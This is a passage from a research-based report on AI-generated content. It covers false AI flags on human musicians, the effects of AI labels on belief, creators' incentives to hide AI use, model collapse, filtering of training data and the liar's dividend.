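where v · n measures how far the document lies in the AI direction. This correction reduced the average bias of five retrievers by between 33% and 90% in the five collections for which the researchers give detailed results. It doesn't require the engine to decide which pages are AI-generated, so no author receives a false flag.

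Another approach is to change the training examples so that relevant and irrelevant passages have a similar style. In Huang and colleagues' test, this cut the average bias by about three-quarters compared with standard training, but it also made the retriever less accurate.

These experiments used research models, short passages and AI rewrites of human text. Commercial engines also rank pages using other signals, such as links, which would tend to favour human text because AI-generated pages are rarer on well-linked sites. So the experiments don't show whether Google or Bing favours AI-generated pages overall.

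To demote AI-generated text by origin, a search engine would do better to judge whole sites than single pages. At the error rates in He and Govindan's test, only about 19 of the roughly 2,470 sites they flagged in Bing's results would be human-made, a precision of more than 99%. Some of these errors would be foreseeable. For example, their method wrongly flagged a human-made site that hosts the text of the Bible, which appears so often in training data that language models predict it unusually well.

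## What flags and labels do to creators and audiences

A wrong flag can block a musician's release or cut off a video maker's income, and the creator may never learn what triggered it. An "AI-generated" label does less damage, but in several experiments it made people slightly less willing to believe a post, even when the post was true.

### Human work that companies mistook for AI

In April 2026, the distributor TuneCore flagged new music by the American metal band Zao as AI-generated. Zao had used TuneCore for more than ten years but couldn't reach a person who would explain the decision, VICE reported. The band posted a screenshot of its recording software and pointed out that the songs contained breaths and timing errors. Heaven's Metal Magazine's *ZAO Flagged for Generative AI* (2026) reports that TuneCore reversed the decision after the band complained.

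TuneCore also refused to distribute an album by the Jamaican dancehall singer Papa Michigan because of one track. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026), TuneCore's notice cited "indicators suggesting the use of generative AI tools", but the part quoted in the article doesn't say what the indicators were. Michigan posted footage of the studio and the musicians, then appealed and asked for a human moderator. The outcome of the appeal is unclear. He released the album on 14 August without the track.

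The independent artist JKLN said she wrote, produced, recorded and mixed her song "I Need U" herself. Her distributor, Ditto Music, still pulled it from Apple Music, iTunes and TikTok after it was flagged as AI, though the song stayed on Spotify, according to Wieduwilt's *Real artist's song flagged as AI*. In the forum thread *How does iMusician evaluate and label tracks that use AI*, another musician complained that his distributor automatically flags his music as AI-generated. He uses AI tools for mastering but records his Tuvan throat singing without any processing.

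Nobody outside these companies knows which features of the songs caused the flags. Evon Mullings, who manages the Jamaica Music Society, told the Gleaner that perfectly timed drums and heavy Auto-Tune can mislead detectors. iMusician's *AI false positives in music* also says that human-made music can have the features detectors look for. But Zao had not corrected the timing of its recordings, so perfect timing can't explain why its music was flagged.

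The evidence is weaker for YouTube creators who never appear on camera. Constantin reports that YouTube has tuned its recommender to favour videos with human faces, which would penalise human narrators along with AI-generated channels. This claim relies on creators' accounts. One creator, Doctor NOS, who has 1.7 million subscribers, said that most people who make similar videos without showing their faces were losing their income. Competition from AI-generated channels could also have reduced their views. Some creators have responded by hiring cheap on-camera hosts. None of the accounts describes a successful appeal.

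Writers and illustrators face similar suspicion. In December 2022 a moderator of Reddit's r/Art forum banned the illustrator Ben Moran because a digital painting looked AI-generated. Moran offered to provide the working file, but the moderator did not lift the ban. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that freelance writers had lost work after AI detectors flagged their articles.

These cases show that errors happen, but not how often. Musicians with fans and press contacts are more likely to attract attention, and people who did use AI can also claim to be innocent. Distributors check so many songs that even an excellent detector would wrongly reject some. Mullings said that wrong rejections were becoming more common, but the number could rise simply because distributors are checking more songs.

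### How creators can appeal

Music distributors usually ask for proof that a person made the song. Ditto Music's *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?* lists two kinds of evidence:

- signs of a real, active artist, such as old social media accounts, concert footage or press coverage
- signs of the work itself, such as project files, demos, separate recordings of each part or footage of the recording process

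Ditto promises to review the evidence within seven days. Concert footage and press coverage favour established artists, because someone who records alone at home may have none. Project files are fairer, but musicians have to keep them. MusicHub treats a rejection as final unless the artist files an eligible appeal.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to explain its decision to the user when it removes, demotes or withholds payment for their content because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision.

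Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain for free for at least six months after a moderation decision. Platforms may not use software alone to decide these complaints. Under Article 21, users can also go to a certified outside body, although its decisions don't bind the platform. Small companies are generally exempt from both articles.

The Act covers demotion as well as deletion, but it leaves gaps. If a recommender ranks videos with faces higher, the platform has not restricted a particular video for breaking its terms, so it may not have to send the creator a notice. A label that changes neither visibility nor income probably falls outside these rules too. Musicians often deal only with a distributor, so it is less clear whether the streaming service owes them an explanation.

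Platforms' appeal procedures don't help creators when the public accuses them of using AI. Fans accused the metal band Void Awaken because its music sounded polished, and a music site investigated and defended the band. In 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In*, a volunteer who tracks AI-generated music on Spotify acknowledged that false positives would happen.

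### How labels change belief

Researchers measure a label's effect by showing the same item to some people with the label and to others without it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a news article about universal basic income. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed people Instagram-style posts and asked whether the events pictured had happened. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, combined true and false claims with real and AI-generated images.

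Two other experiments used political material. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* tested news posts, and *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested arguments about public policy.

| Experiment | People | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 British adults | Perceived accuracy fell by 0.163 points on a five-point scale |
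| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 Instagram users in Germany | Perceived authenticity of AI-generated images fell by 0.27 standard deviations |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 people in the EU and US | People rejected 84.9% of false claims with labelled AI-generated images, compared with 82.1% when the images had no label |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | 11,044 people in two experiments | Belief and willingness to share fell, even for true claims |
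| *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* | More than 1,500 Americans | No change in how far the messages shifted opinions |

Labels have small effects on belief, and these don't necessarily extend to opinions. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the policy messages shifted views by almost ten percentage points whether or not they carried an AI label. Wang and colleagues found that their label reduced interest in universal basic income but not support for it.

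In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images. They seemed to treat the label as a sign that the claim was false, although it described only the origin of the image. The same thing happened in a group for which the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a third of the posts.

Overall, the labels did not help people tell true claims from false ones. People's d′, the measure used earlier to compare people and AI models, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone with no preference for either answer would therefore judge about 59% of claims correctly without labels and 58% with them. The drop was barely statistically significant, but the result gives no reason to expect labels to protect people against misinformation.

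Results vary between experiments. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments in which labels changed what people believed about an image's origin but not whether they thought it was true. The Debrief reported that in a study of science posts with more than 400 participants, a label made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. The label's wording and the subject may explain some of these differences, but Pawelczyk and colleagues found almost the same effect whether the label said "Misleading" or "AI-generated".

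Familiarity with AI may also weaken a label's effect. Wang and colleagues gave half their participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article, and the label reduced perceived accuracy less in that group. They ran the experiment in mid-2024, when only 7% of the British public used ChatGPT weekly, so the same label might have a smaller effect now.

### Sharing and liking

The evidence on sharing is mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels made people less willing to share posts, but *It Works When It Works* found no effect on people's intention to engage with them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises another experiment in which labels about AI origin had little effect on engagement, while labels that warned of harm were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. All three experiments measured intentions,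 and people may behave differently in a real feed.

An AI label can make people like an item less even if they prefer it to human work. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 US adults rated AI-generated portraits as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people. Telling participants that AI had made a portrait lowered its rating.

People's beliefs about an item's origin may matter more than its label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI-generated image. On average, neither the image nor the label had much effect on demand for the outlet's newsletter. But many people thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and those who believed either image was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter. The researchers could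 not assign these beliefs at random. People who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference.

### Whether unlabelled posts gain credibility

If a platform labels some AI-generated images, users may assume that the rest are real. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by labelling only three of the six AI-generated images each person saw. The "AI-generated" label reduced an image's perceived authenticity by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels on other images raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations.

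A platform's labels can therefore increase trust in the AI-generated images it misses. If it labels a share c of AI-generated images, the average change in their perceived authenticity is

−0.091 × c + 0.019 × (1 − c)

If a platform labelled about 17% of AI-generated images, the labels would not change people's average trust in those images. If it labelled fewer, average trust would be higher than with no labels. At 33%, the share of posts that platforms labelled in Indicator's October 2025 test, average trust would fall by 0.017, compared with 0.091 if the platform labelled everything. This calculation assumes that the gain in trust for unlabelled images doesn't depend on how many labels people see.

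Some of that extra trust is deserved, because many unlabelled images are real. The gain was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI-generated images, though the second figure was not statistically significant. If the 0.011 figure is correct, the break-even point falls from 17% to 11%.

Real photographs can also mislead, for example when someone posts an old picture with a false caption. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw AI labels were more likely to believe false claims posted with human-made images, although a label on other posts gives no reason to believe those claims.

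### What people say they want and what they do

People want labels despite these side effects. In Deezer's November 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% agreed that both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music should carry clear labels, Wendel reported. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, 75.7% of participants in the groups with labels wanted them on real social media, and 13.5% did not.

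Fewer people want to avoid AI-generated music than want it labelled. In Deezer's survey, 41% of music streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated songs, while 61% would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. A label lets both groups choose, so these answers are consistent with the demand for labels, but they suggest that wanting a label is poor evidence of wanting demotion. Lower pay has more support, with 69% of respondents saying that fully AI-generated music should earn less than human-made music (Deezer, 2025).

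Attitudes toward AI music have also become more negative. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* cites a report by the entertainment research company Luminate, which found that net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. A negative figure means more people were uncomfortable with AI in music than comfortable. About a third were indifferent.

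Some openly AI-generated acts have still found an audience. Xania Monet and Breaking Rust both reached the Billboard charts, and Monet's creator, the poet Telisha Jones, signed a record deal reportedly worth millions of dollars. Two successful acts can't show how most listeners respond to disclosure. The share of Tidal's listeners who turned on its filter would be a more direct test of what people want than their answers to a survey.

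### When creators choose to hide AI use

If a label reduces an item's audience, its creator has a reason to hide the use of AI. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a mathematical model of this choice. Each creator can make something without AI, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and hide it. The model uses five quantities:

- v is the quality of the AI-generated item, where human work has a quality of 1.
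- f is the share of its value that the item keeps when viewers know AI made it. It varies between creators.
- β is the probability that the platform detects hidden AI use.
- k is the share of the remaining value that survives the loss of trust when the platform catches a creator hiding AI use.
- p is the platform's penalty for hiding it.

Income rises in proportion to quality, so a human-made item earns 1. Before the platform takes its commission, a creator who discloses AI use earns f × v. One who hides it can expect

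β × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v

The first part is what the creator earns if caught, and the second is what the creator earns otherwise. Production costs are the same either way, so hiding pays better when

f < ((1 − β) × v − β × p) / (v × (1 − β × k))

The next table applies this condition to AI-generated work that is as good as human work (v = 1), with k = 0.8, a value Wu and colleagues use in their examples. Penalties are a percentage of what a human-made item earns.

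| Detection accuracy | Hiding pays without a penalty if a label leaves less than | Hiding pays with a 20% penalty if a label leaves less than | Penalty at which hiding never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% of the value | 54% of the value | 67% |
| 90% | 36% of the value | Never pays | 11% |
| 99% | 5% of the value | Never pays | 1% |

Better detection and higher penalties for hiding AI use encourage creators to disclose it. A smaller penalty may be enough if creators can switch to making the work without AI. For example, suppose the platform takes 30% of income, human work costs 0.5 to make, AI halves that cost, and detection is 60% accurate. Without a penalty, creators avoid AI if a label would leave them with less than 51% of the work's value, hide it if they would keep 51–77%, and disclose it if they would keep more. A penalty of 11% is enough to stop anyone from hiding it.

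Penalties for AI use itself have the opposite effect. Under a ban such as Tidal's, disclosed work earns nothing, so f is zero. Hiding AI use then pays unless the platform adds a penalty for dishonesty, and the last column of the table shows how large that penalty must be. Removing the traces of AI strengthens the incentive to hide it, because it lowers the chance of detection.

Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that creators can declare an AI persona themselves. Spotify then stops recommending the profile by default, so an honest creator may lose much of their audience. Royalty fraudsters have a reason to hide AI use if the platform withholds royalties for it, but not if it only adds a label.

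Wu and colleagues conclude that a platform profits from requiring disclosure only when the quality of AI-generated content and its cost savings are both moderate. If AI-generated work becomes much better than human work, the platform earns more by dropping the penalty and letting creators hide AI use. With a quality of 2 and the other values in the example unchanged, 77% of creators would hide it. Under a disclosure rule, better detection also reduces the platform's profit once AI-generated content is valuable enough, because more of that content loses value when viewers learn its origin.

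The model leaves out much of the harm to human creators. In the model, the detector is equally accurate on human and AI-generated work, so at 60% accuracy it wrongly flags 40% of human work. Every wrongly flagged creator then wins a free appeal. But Papa Michigan appealed and still released his album without the song. If appeals take time or fail, wrong flags reduce income from human work and make using AI more attractive by comparison.

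## What happens as the generated share keeps rising

The AI-generated share of uploads can rise much faster than the AI-generated share of what people play, read or watch. This matters because some harms grow with uploads and others with consumption. On music services, AI-generated tracks make up around half of new deliveries but at most a few per cent of streams. The pattern is similar on the web, where Visokay and colleagues found that the least-linked 99% of domains, mostly sites run by small businesses, local organisations and individuals, accounted for 79% of the growth in AI-generated or AI-edited pages between December 2021 and August 2026.

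### Who pays for uploads and who pays for plays

Storage and checking costs depend on uploads, and they grow faster than the AI share suggests. If a service receives h human-made tracks a day and a share b of all deliveries is AI-generated, it receives a total of

h / (1 − b)

If a platform receives 100,000 human-made tracks a day, its total daily deliveries are 200,000 at an AI share of 50%, 1 million at 90% and 10 million at 99%. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 1,000 human-made tracks a day at each share. If it also caught 90% of the AI-generated tracks, reviewers would have to find those 1,000 among 91,000 flagged tracks at an AI share of 50% and among 8.9 million at 99%.

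When a music service pays royalties from a common pot, it divides the money by streams. AI-generated music with 0.5% of the streams therefore earns about 0.5% of the money, whether it makes up 40% or 90% of uploads. Musicians with regular listeners lose little income to songs that few people play.

Newcomers are more exposed, because a recommender has to try out new songs to learn who likes them. Suppose a service sets aside 10 million trial plays a day for new tracks. If it receives only the 100,000 human-made tracks, each gets 100 plays. If it also receives 900,000 AI-generated tracks and can't identify them, each track gets ten. Flagging and excluding about 810,000 of the AI-generated tracks would raise this to about 53. Demotion may therefore help unknown musicians more than stars, even if AI-generated music never becomes popular.

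The harm from misinformation depends on how many people see and believe it. A single convincing video can mislead millions while making up almost none of a platform's uploads, so a low average share of viewing does not mean the harm is small.

### How a model loses rare cases

Developers train new generators partly on material from the web, which now includes the output of older generators. The damage this can cause is called model collapse. Researchers define it in several ways, but a small example is enough to show the basic mechanism.

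Suppose a music model learns from 100 human-made songs: 90 pop songs, nine jazz songs and one recording of throat singing. The model learns these proportions perfectly and generates 100 new songs, and the next model learns only from those. If a kind of song has a share q of the training set and the model generates M songs, the chance that it disappears is

(1 − q)^M

The chance that throat singing disappears in one generation is 0.99^100, or 37%. For jazz, it is less than 0.01%. A genre that has disappeared can't return, because no later model is trained on it. The chance that throat singing has disappeared therefore rises to 53% after two generations and more than 80% after ten, even though every model learns without error.

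Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that this process eventually leaves only one kind of output. They also tested it by repeatedly fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on text from its previous version. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell only slightly when each round included a random 10% of the original human text. In the music example, the same policy would give throat singing a one in ten chance of returning in each generation.

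In practice, developers keep the human data after training each model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two policies using small language models trained on children's stories. The error rose with every generation when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the output to the existing data. The larger training set doesn't fully explain the difference, because models still got worse when the synthetic set grew to the same size but contained none of the original stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not people wrote it.

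The researchers also analysed a simple linear model. If E is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is

- E × n if new data replace the old
- at most E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the data accumulate

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original under the first policy and at most 1.55 times the original under the second. Under the second policy, it never exceeds 1.65 times the original, however many generations follow.

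Models can still lose details when data accumulates. In one such test with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly. The later models still varied major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

### What later research concludes

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. The error measure for Shumailov and colleagues' language models, for example, rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That is collapse if the word means any lasting damage or the appearance of errors no earlier model made, but not if it means error that grows without limit.

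Schaeffer and colleagues, who include some of the researchers behind the accumulation experiments, consider a catastrophic decline unlikely. They calculate that the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the size of the training set multiplied by its diversity, which for web-scale data means trillions of model generations. But they expect models to lose rare material, though they can't say how much or how quickly. Both forecasts can be right because, as in the song example, a case that appears exactly once in the training set has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the next generation, however large the set is.

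*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, and argues that mixing in real data does not prevent model collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the result as 0.1% synthetic data being enough to halt progress in some cases. Progress here means improvement as a model gets more data, so a model could stop improving and still be useful. The theory also counts any data that differ statistically from the real data as synthetic, which could include human writing from an unsuitable source.

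In other theoretical work, the outcome depends on conditions that are hard to check for a commercial model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a standard training method can avoid collapse even as the human share approaches zero, if each generation has enough samples and certain assumptions hold. It also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that earlier positive results depended on a growing supply of real data and on simplified models.

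The largest experiment here covered a single generation of models. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch were riskier. A one-third share eventually helped, but models trained on a two-thirds share did worse than those trained on ordinary web text.

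Rephrased pages keep the facts and subjects that people chose, while a model has to supply most of the content of a generated textbook. AI-assisted pages may therefore do less harm in training than fully AI-generated ones. The estimate that 24% of web pages contain AI text counts both kinds, so it doesn't show how many fully generated pages a developer would collect. Kang and colleagues also knew which text was synthetic and chose its proportion, which is much harder for a developer using pages from the open web.

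### Filtering training data

A developer who wants to limit the AI share of a training set can run a detector over it. If b is the AI share before filtering, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share that remains is

b × (1 − r) / (b × (1 − r) + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

If 24% of pages contain AI text, and a filter removes 90% of those pages and wrongly removes 1% of the others, about 3% of the remaining pages would contain AI text. To reduce this to 0.1%, the filter would have to catch about 99.7% of the pages with AI text, which is unrealistic for a collection that includes edited and paraphrased pages.

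Developers can tolerate more false positives than platforms can, because nobody loses income when a developer leaves their page out of the training data. If a stricter filter caught 99% of AI text and discarded 10% of human text, the remaining text would be about 0.35% AI-generated. But if the detector often mistakes the English of non-native writers for AI text, the filter will disproportionately remove their writing and cause some of the loss of diversity it was meant to prevent.

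*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists watermarks among the proposed remedies. They work best when a company filters out its own models' output, because it holds the key needed to detect them. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume a developer controls the training loop, knows the generator or has labels for the data. Someone who downloads an unlabelled collection from the web may meet none of these conditions.

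Filtering may also matter less for very large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough computing power, models trained on unfiltered web data can outperform those trained on filtered data. It projects that reaching this point with a raw web archive could take up to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The data predated 2023 and probably contained little AI text, so the result doesn't show that developers can ignore the AI-generated pages published since.

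The simplest way to filter out AI-generated content is by date, because text and music from before 2022 are almost entirely human-made. Schaeffer and colleagues say that leading AI companies have already stored such data. An old archive can preserve rare cases, but it contains no new events, slang or musical styles.

### Recommenders that learn from machine-written reviews

Recommenders learn from what people post, so AI-generated text can affect them too. Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, measured this effect with 56,593 TripAdvisor hotel reviews from 2002 to 2012, before chatbots could have written them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to make two versions of each review. For the AI-polished version, the model received the original text and the guest's star ratings. For the fully AI-generated version, it received only the ratings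 and facts about the hotel and the stay.

The researchers then trained a recommender to predict how many stars a guest would give a hotel, based on the guest's earlier reviews and earlier reviews of the hotel. The table shows the root mean square error, which is the typical prediction error in stars, with large errors weighted more heavily.

| Reviews in training | Reviews in testing | Error | Reduction compared with no reviews |
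|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.154 | – |
| Human | Human | 1.014 | 12.1% |
| AI-polished | AI-polished | 1.029 | 10.8% |
| Fully AI-generated | Fully AI-generated | 1.052 | 8.8% |
| Human | Fully AI-generated | 1.011 | 12.4% |
| Fully AI-generated | Human | 1.041 | 9.8% |

A recommender trained on AI-generated reviews did better than one trained without reviews, but one trained on human reviews did best. The recommender trained on human reviews also did better when the test reviews were AI-generated. A platform whose new reviews are increasingly synthetic could therefore benefit from training on its older human reviews, if it can identify them.

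The AI versions lost much of the originals' variety. The human reviews contained about 193,000 different words, the polished ones 103,000 and the fully generated ones 18,000. Some of the missing words were probably misspellings, but the range of emotions also narrowed. Asking the model for an encouraging, constructive or critical tone recovered part of the lost accuracy, with errors between 1.030 and 1.038.

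This design probably understates the damage that fake reviews would do. Every synthetic review matched the ratings of a real guest who had stayed at the hotel, so it still contained true information that a fraudster's review of a hotel he never visited would lack. The study also replaced all the reviews at once and trained each recommender only once, so it didn't measure what happens when recommendations influence the next round of reviews.

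### AI-generated tracks in "human" reference collections

Detectors need examples of human work, both for training and for setting thresholds. As AI-generated uploads spread, examples that are certainly human become harder to collect. Du and colleagues encountered this problem when an early version of their music detector gave unusually high scores to some supposedly human tracks from Jamendo. A group of accounts appeared to have posted AI-generated music, judging by the tracks' release dates and formulaic titles and the accounts' registration dates and other uploads.

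Removing 32 of these tracks raised the detector's recall on Suno from 47.3% to 84.9% at the same 5% target false positive rate. A small number of tracks could matter this much because a strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring human examples. The final detector ran 12 tests, and about nine of the 2,000 reference tracks set the threshold for each one. A few Suno songs among those nine would raise the threshold so much that the detector missed most other Suno songs.

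Contamination also distorts measurements of the false positive rate. If a share c of the "human" test tracks is really AI-generated, the measured rate is

(1 − c) × f + c × r

Suppose a detector never flags human music and catches 90% of AI-generated music, but one in 200 of the tracks labelled "human" in its test set is AI-generated. Its measured false positive rate would be 0.45%, more than 20 times the rate that Ircam Amplify claims for its detector. Confirming a rate that low would require a test set with fewer mislabelled tracks.

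Cleaning a collection with another detector creates the opposite problem. Du and colleagues excluded tracks from the music site Pixabay that a separately trained detector had flagged. This probably removed some AI-generated songs, but it may also have removed human songs that detectors tend to misclassify, which would make the measured false positive rate too low. The account evidence they used for Jamendo is safer because it doesn't depend on how the music sounds.

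The AI-generated half of a test collection can be faulty too. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) examines text-detection benchmarks in which the AI-generated examples contain telltale signs that anyone could delete. A detector that learns those signs may do well on the benchmark but miss AI text once someone has removed them.

### When people dismiss real evidence as fake

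The spread of convincing fakes also helps people who want to deny something real. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. It depends on how widespread people think fakes are, so it can grow even if few people encounter one.

Suppose politicians always deny fake videos of themselves and deny real ones half the time. A denial then doubles the odds that a video is fake. If viewers think 1% of such videos are fake, they should put the chance that a denied video is fake at only about 2%, but if they think 50% are fake, they should put it at about 67%.

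Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the effect in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, reported in *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants read about real political scandals and saw different invented responses from the politician. Falsely calling the story misinformation won the politician more support than staying silent or apologising. The false claims worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video, and they did not reduce general trust in the media.

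The experiments predate the current video generators, so video may now offer less protection against false denials. People already doubt real images without a politician prompting them, as Microsoft's image quiz showed.

A platform's detector is little help when someone falsely claims that a real video is AI-generated. Published video detectors miss most AI-generated clips after re-posting, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a video is real. A signed record from the camera would be much stronger.

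### Flagging the synthetic or certifying the human

When most content is AI-generated, platforms can either look for the generated items and treat everything else as human, or ask people to prove that their work is human and treat everything else as doubtful.

The best argument for flagging is that honest creators don't have to do anything. Flagging also covers old files and anonymous uploads, and as the AI share rises, a larger fraction of flagged items are actually AI-generated. Its weakness is that the number of AI-generated items it misses also grows.

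One advantage of certifying human work is that creators want to keep the evidence attached, whereas many uploaders of AI-generated content want to remove evidence of its origin. Platforms also don't have to update certificates whenever a new generator appears, and the number of human works to certify stays the same if AI output grows tenfold.

Certificates can still be false, for example when someone submits faked project files. The next table compares the two approaches using hypothetical figures. It assumes that the detector flags 90% of AI-generated items and 1% of human-made ones, and that half of human-made items and 1% of AI-generated ones have a certificate.

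| AI share of uploads | AI share of unflagged items | AI share of certified items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 47.6% | 15.3% |
| 99% | 90.9% | 66.4% |

Whatever the proportion of AI-generated uploads, a selection based on certification contains less AI-generated work than one based on the detector, but certification too becomes unreliable when AI-generated uploads vastly outnumber human ones. In this example, it excludes half of all human work, compared with 1% for the detector.

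Some people would be more likely than others to fall in the half that certification excludes. Like distributors' appeals, certification would favour established musicians. A photographer may not be able to afford a camera that signs its pictures. Someone who films police violence may have good reason to avoid a record of who made the video and where. A writer may not have kept drafts. Visokay and colleagues describe a case that was unresolved when they wrote. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI.

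Making certificates voluntary would not fully protect these creators, because each person who obtains one gives platforms and audiences more reason to distrust those who can't. If half of uploads are AI-generated and half of human creators have certificates, 67% of the uncertified items are AI-generated, assuming no certificates are false. If 90% of human creators have them, that share rises to 91%.

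A platform could exclude fewer human musicians by asking for proof only when its detector flags a track. If musicians uploaded 100,000 human-made tracks a day and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, 1,000 tracks would need proof. If half of those had it, 500 would remain wrongly flagged, while a rule requiring a certificate for every track would exclude 50,000. Listeners would still hear the AI-generated tracks that the detector missed.
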